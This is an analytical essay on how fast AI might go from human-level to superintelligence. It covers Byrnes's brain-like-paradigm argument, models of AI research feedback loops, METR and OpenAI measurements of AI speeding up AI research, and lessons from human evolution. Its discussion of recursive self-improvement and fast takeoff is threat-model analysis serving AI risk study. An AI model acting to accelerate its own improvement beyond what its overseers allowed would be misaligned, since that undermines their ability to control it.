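The hardware estimate rests on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². A commenter put a human brain's lifetime computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times as much. Even that would have cost only about $200,000 in 2025, so training would be cheap on either estimate.

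Most arguments for a very fast takeoff rely on AI that improves itself, but Byrnes's argument does not. He explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how difficult the system is to improve. In forecasts based on self-improvement, AI systems add more and more effort, which grows faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks that in the right paradigm the difficulty would be low, so a few people could make very fast progress. An AI that was good at AI research would only shorten an already short period.

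### Why nobody would have found it yet

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so somebody should have found a far better method by now if one existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare in very profitable technologies, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

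AI Impacts had already examined a general version of Byrnes's view, which it calls the "one algorithm" argument. If intelligence is both simple and valuable, researchers might discover it in a few steps, perhaps only one, each bringing a huge advance. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions often caused jumps. Byrnes's cortex argument gives some support to the first condition, but his list of exceptions is weak evidence for the second because he chose the examples for being exceptions.

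AI Impacts also considers whether a new technology could start at a high level. This can happen on measures that matter little, such as width. The first aeroplane was already forty feet wide, and nobody had to build tiny ones first. On measures that matter more, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, people have usually made progress by other means already, so a new invention has to compete with those. Language models now make this competition much harder, which could delay a brain-like system's visible arrival without making the eventual jump any larger.

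Many people are now looking for alternatives to today's systems. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, who denies that enlarging language models will be enough to reach human-level AI. It also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks an age of research has returned. Having more researchers makes an early discovery more likely, but a company with billions of dollars and investors to satisfy also has reasons to announce promising results early. Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers whose published experiments on toy models have few readers outside the field.

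### What could slow it down

Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name a bottleneck that would let the new paradigm do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one. He also expects that once researchers understood the brain's workings in outline, some 100,000 existing papers on its details would help them.

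Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that the bottleneck would be efficiency. The first working version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best human experts, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. Somebody would therefore train a less efficient version in a data centre and use it to automate much of AI research long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

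By Byrnes's figures, even a version that needed a thousand times more computation than the one he describes would be affordable, since it would take about as much as training GPT-4 did in 2022. It is less clear whether anybody would pay for it, because a company would first have to recognise the method as promising.

Greenblatt also doubted that a simple core implies quick development. The essentials of modern language models would fit into a thirty-page guide, but researchers took many years to develop them. He expected developers to combine the new method with imitation, or with language models themselves, so it would first reach users as an improvement to existing products. Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way, just as being forced by a device to parrot every remark they heard would hinder someone's understanding. He then compared language models to the Go programs that came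 before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that those programs were not much worse than humans. By that analogy, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new paradigm appeared, so the breakthrough would come in a world that AI had already changed a great deal.

AlphaZero also supports the argument less than it first seems to. Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero's strength by two to four standard deviations (a measure of how widely human players differ). It would have needed roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled play, two standard deviations above the median, to clearly superhuman play, at 7.5. For AI systems that match top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation. But companies already own data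 centres with more chips than that, so the climb could still be fast if human-level AI really needed only one graphics card.

Another reader argued that evolution works by small steps, each useful in itself. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty innovations, researchers might get a weak general system from the first few and then need a long time to find the rest. Another commenter replied that engineers invented the steam engine gradually, but someone copying a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in. Byrnes replied that a partial brain-like system might well work, but not well enough to do anything that language models cannot. This plausibly explains why such a system would appear late, but not why the remaining innovations should take only 30 person-years.

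In July 2026 Byrnes added a note on the long run of efficiency gains in language models, which Greenblatt had used as a guide to the next paradigm. Byrnes thinks that people usually exaggerate these gains, and that the real gains come from the models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like system would not share.

### Whether language models will get there first

Byrnes only briefly addresses the possibility that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival. In 2025 he stated that they never would, and that people would find out quite soon. He has since made clear that he expects them to keep improving. Such improvement need not lead to superintelligence, since chess engines also get stronger with every release but remain useless for anything except chess.

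Byrnes gives part of the reasoning in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers now use it heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes argues that it adds much less to a model than imitation does, and he illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a model with random settings would solve a problem once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, imitation raises this to once in a thousand, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Imitation has then doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and reinforcement learning about 10 times.

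Byrnes admits that the last ten doublings make an enormous practical difference. But he argues that reinforcement learning has not built a new body of knowledge inside language models, whereas AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He maintains that humans can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models never will. He finds it hard to turn this claim into predictions about what future models will fail to do, which makes it difficult to test.

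Language models might also discover the new paradigm themselves. In 2025 Byrnes expected them only to help with the research, as tools such as the programming library PyTorch do. He did not much care who made the discovery, because his concern was what would happen afterwards. But who makes it greatly affects how much warning people would get. One commenter noted that models able to invent a better paradigm would presumably have to match human researchers first, so the public would see strong AI well before the jump.

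Byrnes guessed in 2025 that a new paradigm was 5 to 25 years away. In May 2026, Scott Alexander used Lindy's Law to estimate the timing in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that something should last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so an equally important advance should come in about nine more years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so an advance as important as that should come in about sixteen.

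The rule also gives the chance of an earlier arrival. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a paradigm's life, the chance that a paradigm t years old will be replaced within the next r years is r ÷ (r + t). For the transformer, which is nine years old, the chance is 50% within nine years (9 ÷ 18) and 25% within three (3 ÷ 12). For deep learning, it reaches 25% after a little more than five years. Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give a 25% chance that the paradigm will arrive within three to five years.

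The rule uses no information about AI except dates, and its answer depends on the date chosen. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries also includes the step-by-step reasoning that models gained in 2024. If AGI needs only another advance of that size, the rule gives an estimate of about two years.

Alexander agrees with Byrnes that a new paradigm could come soon, but he expects much less disruption from it. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, the leading companies would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume from the same level at the same rate. He bases this on earlier paradigms, which let developers keep scaling up after older methods had become inefficient. But he points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computing power in place.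 If a new method were as efficient as Byrnes expects, that computing power could make its arrival more abrupt.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as one example of how a valuable discovery could go unmade. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. Byrnes imagined someone objecting that companies would surely have solved the problem if they had spent billions on it, as they had on AI. He answered that they might have, but not necessarily. He added that the proof need not be complicated, because many proofs look elegant once found.

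A month later, in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison quotes, wrote that there was obviously no clear prospect yet of an AI proof of the hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis. In the attempt, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

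On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. People following the subject had seen partial successes, but the full proof came only three months after Claude's reported failure.

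Byrnes had said only that money might not be enough, so the proof does not contradict him. It does support the imagined objector, because an AI company's effort solved a problem that had been open for 167 years. The proof has not turned out to be simple, either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a number theorist who finds in it most of the number theory of the last fifty years, and reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A short proof may still exist, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, already lists a shortened version from November 25. But the length of one proof is almost no evidence about whether intelligence has a simple core.

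The proof bears more directly on the claim that language models will stall. The ceiling at existing human knowledge that Byrnes described in 2025 now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. Human guidance explains part of the success. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months and steered the search from a simpler setting, although he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But guidance cannot explain everything models have done in mathematics. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

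Byrnes's 2026 position is easier to reconcile with the Riemann proof. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, written before the proof appeared, he expected language models to do best where they have both human work to learn from and answers that a computer can check, and mathematics offers both. He also thought that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the results AI had produced up to then, because they fitted into existing ideas. The Riemann proof fits that description less well so far, as a 265-page guide by Rubinstein still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. But the difficulty may come from the proof's length rather than from new concepts.

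The proof also makes it harder to regard language models as mere tools in the search for a new paradigm. Researchers can test a new learning algorithm by running it, which provides some of the automatic checking that helped in mathematics. But these tests are slower, and nobody can state the goal as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis.

Long projects with vague goals, little human guidance and no automatic way to check the results would be a better test of Byrnes's view. If a language model founded and ran a billion-dollar company unaided, that would refute his view by his own standard. If none has done so after several more years of rapid improvement, his claim that language models lack something important will be more credible. That still won't show that the missing part is simple or that somebody will find it suddenly.

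## When AI speeds up AI research

Unlike Byrnes, most people who forecast a very fast takeoff expect AI to help cause it. Once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, each improvement may bring the next one sooner, and a long, smooth rise in capability could become steep without any new kind of discovery.

### The chain reaction

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example of a nuclear pile, where a little more uranium turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. They think AIs able to build smarter AIs could cross a similar threshold.

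Such a threshold could give little warning. Suppose that one improvement made by people lets AI systems find k further improvements of the same size, which lead to k² more, then k³, and so on. For k below 1, the total, including the first improvement, is 1/(1 − k), the sum of the same infinite series that a reader raised in the discussion with Ruthenis. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and it has no limit when k is 1. Raising k from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total, as does raising it from 0 to 0.5. A developer could therefore see modest results for years as AI became a steadily better research assistant, and then get enormous results from a slight further gain.

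However, the sum doesn't show how long the improvements would take. In a nuclear pile, neutrons reproduce within a small fraction of a second, while a round of AI research may take months. If each round took three months and k were 0.99, the first half of the total would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years. Even at k = 1.1, just past the threshold, the number of improvements per round would double only about every seven rounds. For an abrupt jump, k has to keep rising after it passes 1, or the rounds have to become much shorter, and better AI might cause both.

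### Whether each doubling comes faster

In Bostrom's ratio, better AI adds to the effort (optimization power), but the difficulty (recalcitrance) also rises because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

In a simple quantitative model of this, capability grows as cumulative research effort to the power r, so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles capability r times. AI does the research in this model, so the effort per year is proportional to capability.

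Capability then doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI doing the work is twice as capable and works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance changes by this factor with each doubling.

If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

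| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 31 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 years |

With r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, and the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 3.4 years. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of growth hyperbolic. It notes that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before it reaches infinity, bending the curve into an S. Nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

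Early data may not show whether r is above or below the dividing line of 1. The first two doublings take about 2.1 years if r = 0.9 and about 1.9 years if r = 1.1, and errors in measuring capability could easily hide such a small difference.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, research requires only thought. Real AI research also requires computing power, which thinking harder does not immediately increase. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The result is that "effective compute" grows roughly elevenfold a year.

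AI systems that do research would at first mostly affect the third trend, efficiency. If they doubled its pace, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and effective compute about 34-fold. A tenfold gain in effective compute would then take about eight months instead of eleven, which is a significant change but far less than a doubling of overall speed. Most past gains in efficiency came from many small changes, so AI would probably have to find many improvements.

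Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works at full scale until they try it in a large training run, which occupies scarce chips for weeks or months. AI that writes the code faster lets the run start sooner but does not shorten it.

The last omission is the work that AI cannot do. Suppose a project's tasks must be done one after another, and AI does some share of them instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − the share automated), which gives the same numbers as the chain reaction, but here they describe a bottleneck and involve no feedback.

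This arithmetic supports both sides. It implies that AI could take over most research tasks without making progress explosive, but also that automating the last few tasks would matter more than automating all the others. The real effect would be less extreme, because AI needs time and computing power to do its share and researchers can rearrange a project around whatever is slow. *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report from OpenAI, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks and that computing power will matter more as other limits ease.

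### A system that is good only at AI research

AI could start this feedback without being general. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and consists largely of programming, mathematics and the analysis of experiments. A system could be excellent at these and still be unable to run a sales team, argue a case in court or manage a building site, yet it could help build successors that had the missing abilities. People who judged AI by its effect on ordinary jobs might underrate the system until those successors appeared.

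In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about this kind of feedback (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Seventeen described much the same route, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries. One company scientist thought a model that was really good at coding would need only a little more work to become very good at AI research.

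A startup founder in the study argued that a narrow system might not get far in improving itself because it could get stuck wherever it was weak. Models were much stronger in mathematics than in creative writing, for example, and the founder thought that rapid acceleration would become more likely as their abilities became more even. The disagreement is about how many abilities AI research takes. If choosing good research questions requires broad knowledge and judgement, a system might have to be nearly general before it could do the research without people.

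The researchers disagreed about how hard the remaining steps would be. Most of those at the leading companies saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. The academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One professor, though, saw no obstacle and expected AI to search through the enormous number of design choices that affect a model's performance. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

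Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Only two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

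The sample is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. Company researchers have seen progress from the inside, but their employers also have investors to impress. Academics told the interviewers that academic culture rewards scepticism. The split therefore reflects both what people have seen and what their surroundings encourage them to say.

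Participants also disagreed about how visible models capable of AI research would be. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep these models for their own use, and a fifth expected companies to release them.

### Measurements at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under that title, published in November, measured how the company's researchers use AI agents. In March, the agents completed 23% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention. By October they completed 46%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so part of the gain may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

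Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which means writing the software that runs finished models. If research requires both kinds of work, people will still spend a lot of time on inference coding, and progress will depend on how fast they do it.

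Other figures from OpenAI measure its agents' activity rather than research progress. In mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and by October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. But high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output in the September report. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

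Agents also show early signs of contributing ideas. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In 2025, the doctoral student who doubted that language models could change the field had expected AI to find ways, within one or two years, to make pretraining much more efficient. OpenAI's account suggests that AI has at least come close to that milestone, though people still took part and the size of the gain is unclear.

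### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion.

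METR then looked for the effect on the models themselves in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

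Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By the AI Impacts formula, one year at that pace is a discontinuity of 0.9 years. This lead builds up over the year, so nobody would see it as a single leap.

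METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI research assistants have already sped up progress substantially while people still direct the work. METR (2026) had raised that possibility in May, criticising an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking it.

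The size of the effect is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

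Outsiders could hardly have detected the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. It surprised even Greenblatt, a specialist who had argued with Byrnes about efficiency and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

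The acceleration METR measured could be the start of ever shorter doublings or a one-time gain from better tools. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Developers could also choose to hold back. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist urged this in September.

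In the simple model, the outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1, and a single change of pace isn't enough to tell which. After a one-time gain, Anthropic's models would keep improving at about twice the old rate. If the gains compounded, the rate would keep rising, and assessments repeated every few months would show the increase.

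## What human evolution shows

A few years of measurements cannot show whether AI has a threshold ahead of it, so people who expect one often cite human evolution, the only known case of general intelligence arising. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same parts, including a visual cortex, a hippocampus and an amygdala, and humans have no extra part for engineering. The main visible difference is that the human brain is three to four times larger. The two lines separated only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. If a larger and slightly improved ape brain can do so much more, then a modest change can be enough for a mind to cross a threshold, and the same may happen with AI.

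### A larger brain of the same design

The anatomical part of the argument is well supported. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 86 billion neurons for humans, 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. The gap is narrower in the cortex, where humans have about 16 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives cortical figures of 8 billion for chimpanzees and 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans. An elephant has about 250 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion of them are in its cortex.

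The extra neurons in the human brain seem to be organized as they are in other great apes. The cortex has the same layers and the same mix of cell types in all great apes, and *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* suggests that humans simply have more of its repeating units. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons. The genetic change may also have been small. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, slight differences in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth may help account for the brain's larger size.

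It is harder to show that size caused the difference in achievement. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies that counted cortical neurons in different people, and in each the highest count was at least double the lowest. Some of that spread may be measurement error, but if most of it is real, two people's neuron counts can differ by as large a factor as those of the average human and the average chimpanzee, without a comparable gap in what the two people can do.

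Fossils are also hard to reconcile with a threshold that depends on brain size alone. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a great ape's. Modern human brains are about 1,350 to 1,500. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits the species with sophisticated tools.

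### Slow brains and fast history

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the brain itself changed gradually, and the fossils support them. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies covering 233 fossils. He found two long periods of growth, each following a long period with little change. Over the whole 3.2 million years, his trend line shows brain size doubling about every 1.7 million years. The typical change per generation was almost exactly the median that biologists measure in living species.

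Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size and how the species were related. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones. This conflicts with the long pauses that Gingerich found and with the repeated standstills that *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports. The disagreement matters less here than to palaeontologists, because even the growth spurts in Gingerich's data lasted half a million years or more.

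The table compares brain growth with other changes. The dates for brain growth are Gingerich's, and most of those for tools and fire come from Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* gives the first date, though other estimates are nearer 6 million years.

| Years ago | What happened |
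|---|---|
| 7.4 million | Last ancestor shared with chimpanzees |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Brains grow, and hand-axes appear about 1.75 million years ago |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Brain size changes little, and some groups use fire by 780,000 years ago |
| 700,000 to 10,000 | Brains grow again |
| 400,000 | Wooden spears |
| 300,000 | Start of the Middle Stone Age, with more varied tools |
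| 135,000 or earlier | Capacity for language |
| About 10,000 | Farming |

Stone tools come closest to showing a threshold. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make them and compared the counts with those for chimpanzees' tools, inexperienced people's attempts, and randomly flaked stones. Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used one to six steps, no more than in the comparison cases. They used four to seven between then and 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterwards. The upper limit rose by one step in well over two million years, then by eleven in the next 600,000. Paige and Perreault conclude that people had begun to build on what earlier generations knew, which anthropologists call cumulative culture.

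This was quick by evolutionary standards, but 600,000 years is still about 24,000 generations. The change may also have been more gradual than it looks. Key warns that archaeological sites very rarely capture the full period in which people practised a skill.

Language leaves no fossils, so its dates are much less certain. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, argue that the capacity existed by 135,000 years ago. *What is human language, when did it evolve* argues that because all human groups have language, the capacity is probably at least as old as their common ancestors, who lived 150,000 to 200,000 years ago. *On the antiquity of language* argues that language is much older still and evolved through many slow adaptations. Key suggests that people may have needed language to teach one another to make hand-axes, which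 would put its beginnings near 1.8 million years ago.

Some archaeologists once favoured a much later and more sudden change. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* describes Richard Klein's theory that a genetic mutation produced modern behaviour 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. That would be a true case of one last missing part causing an abrupt change in ability. But people had left Africa by about 70,000 years ago, and it is hard to see how a later mutation would have reached all their scattered descendants. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argue instead that modern behaviour built up in Africa over more than 100,000 years.

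Whichever of these dates is right, human mental ability evolved long before it had its largest effects. Farming is only about 10,000 years old, and by then the brain had stopped growing and had begun to shrink slightly. The engineers of the Moon landing had no better brains than hunter-gatherers did. The sudden change was therefore mostly in the effects of an ability that had grown slowly.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against waiting for AI to match people at everything. They compare it to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken "when they're halfway to the moon". Somebody watching only for large effects would have had little reason for concern 20,000 years ago, even though measurements of brains and tools would have shown both changing for more than half a million years.

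### Apes and children on the same tests

If the ability was in place so early, something else must explain why achievements came so late and so fast, and the leading candidate is culture. Humans are unusually good at learning from one another, so knowledge accumulates, and each person starts with skills that nobody could invent alone.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether culture explains humans' cognitive advantage over other apes or whether, as an older idea holds, humans simply have more general intelligence. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. If humans had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on physical tasks, such as tracking a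 hidden reward, as on social ones, such as following somebody's gaze. If culture was the explanation, they should have led mainly on the social tasks.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Judging combined quantities | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
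| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what somebody was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The results fit the cultural explanation, but much of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from a single copying task with only three trials. Without it, the social scores would be about 69% for children and 49% for chimpanzees, a lead of 20 points instead of 38. Participants could also succeed by guessing on most of the physical tasks, which makes differences between species look smaller. The children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts.

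The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers matched them on physical tasks at a quarter of their age. Herrmann and colleagues think the children's physical reasoning is close to that of the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, and that the rest of human cognition comes from culture. They expect that a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. The age difference could also be read as evidence that humans learn faster about everything.

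Later experiments make the test look less sensitive. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on it as the apes, though the cortex of these monkeys has only one to three billion neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens, which have far smaller brains. Either brain size matters little for such skills, or the tasks are too easy to detect what a larger brain adds.

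The apparent gap in social ability between humans and chimpanzees has also narrowed. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked toward the place where a person wrongly believed an object to be, as if they expected the person to search there. Researchers had thought that only humans could track another's false belief in this way.

Culture and individual intelligence may not be rival explanations. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of two closely related species, one of which is more sociable in the wild. The more sociable species was better at solving problems, even though all the animals lived in similar conditions. A species with more chances to learn from others may also evolve greater general intelligence, so that social learning and intelligence grow together.

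### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's objection to the chimpanzee argument, which AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in his essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, does not depend on how this debate turns out. Christiano argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at all three. Evolution did not favor those changes because it does not select for future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing their knowledge on to the next generation. Once conditions changed and these skills became advantageous, they could improve quickly.

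On this view, progress is usually gradual on measures people are trying to improve, but it can jump on measures nobody is working on. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise gradually. AI Impacts adds that humans may not have been exceptional on the measure evolution selected for, which was individuals' short-term physical and social success. If so, somebody who had bred apes for human-like success could probably have produced a slightly inferior human with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

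Dogs are a partial test of this claim. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Evolving alongside humans seems to have given dogs social skills that apes lack, even though dogs have smaller brains. Nobody has bred an animal for inventing things, so the larger claim remains untested.

AI Impacts also argues that if enlarging a system brought such large gains, developers would notice and enlarge their systems early, leaving little of the gain to arrive all at once. Our ancestors could not do this, because a large brain needs a lot of food. Key reviews the theory that better food, which tools helped to provide, made larger brains possible, and that larger brains in turn led to better tools. The timing of human brain growth may therefore reflect diet more than intelligence.

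Ngo thinks Christiano's objection is plausible but far from conclusive. He gave about a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will keep finding all the simple but powerful improvements to AI. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*, and they could make a similar mistake again.

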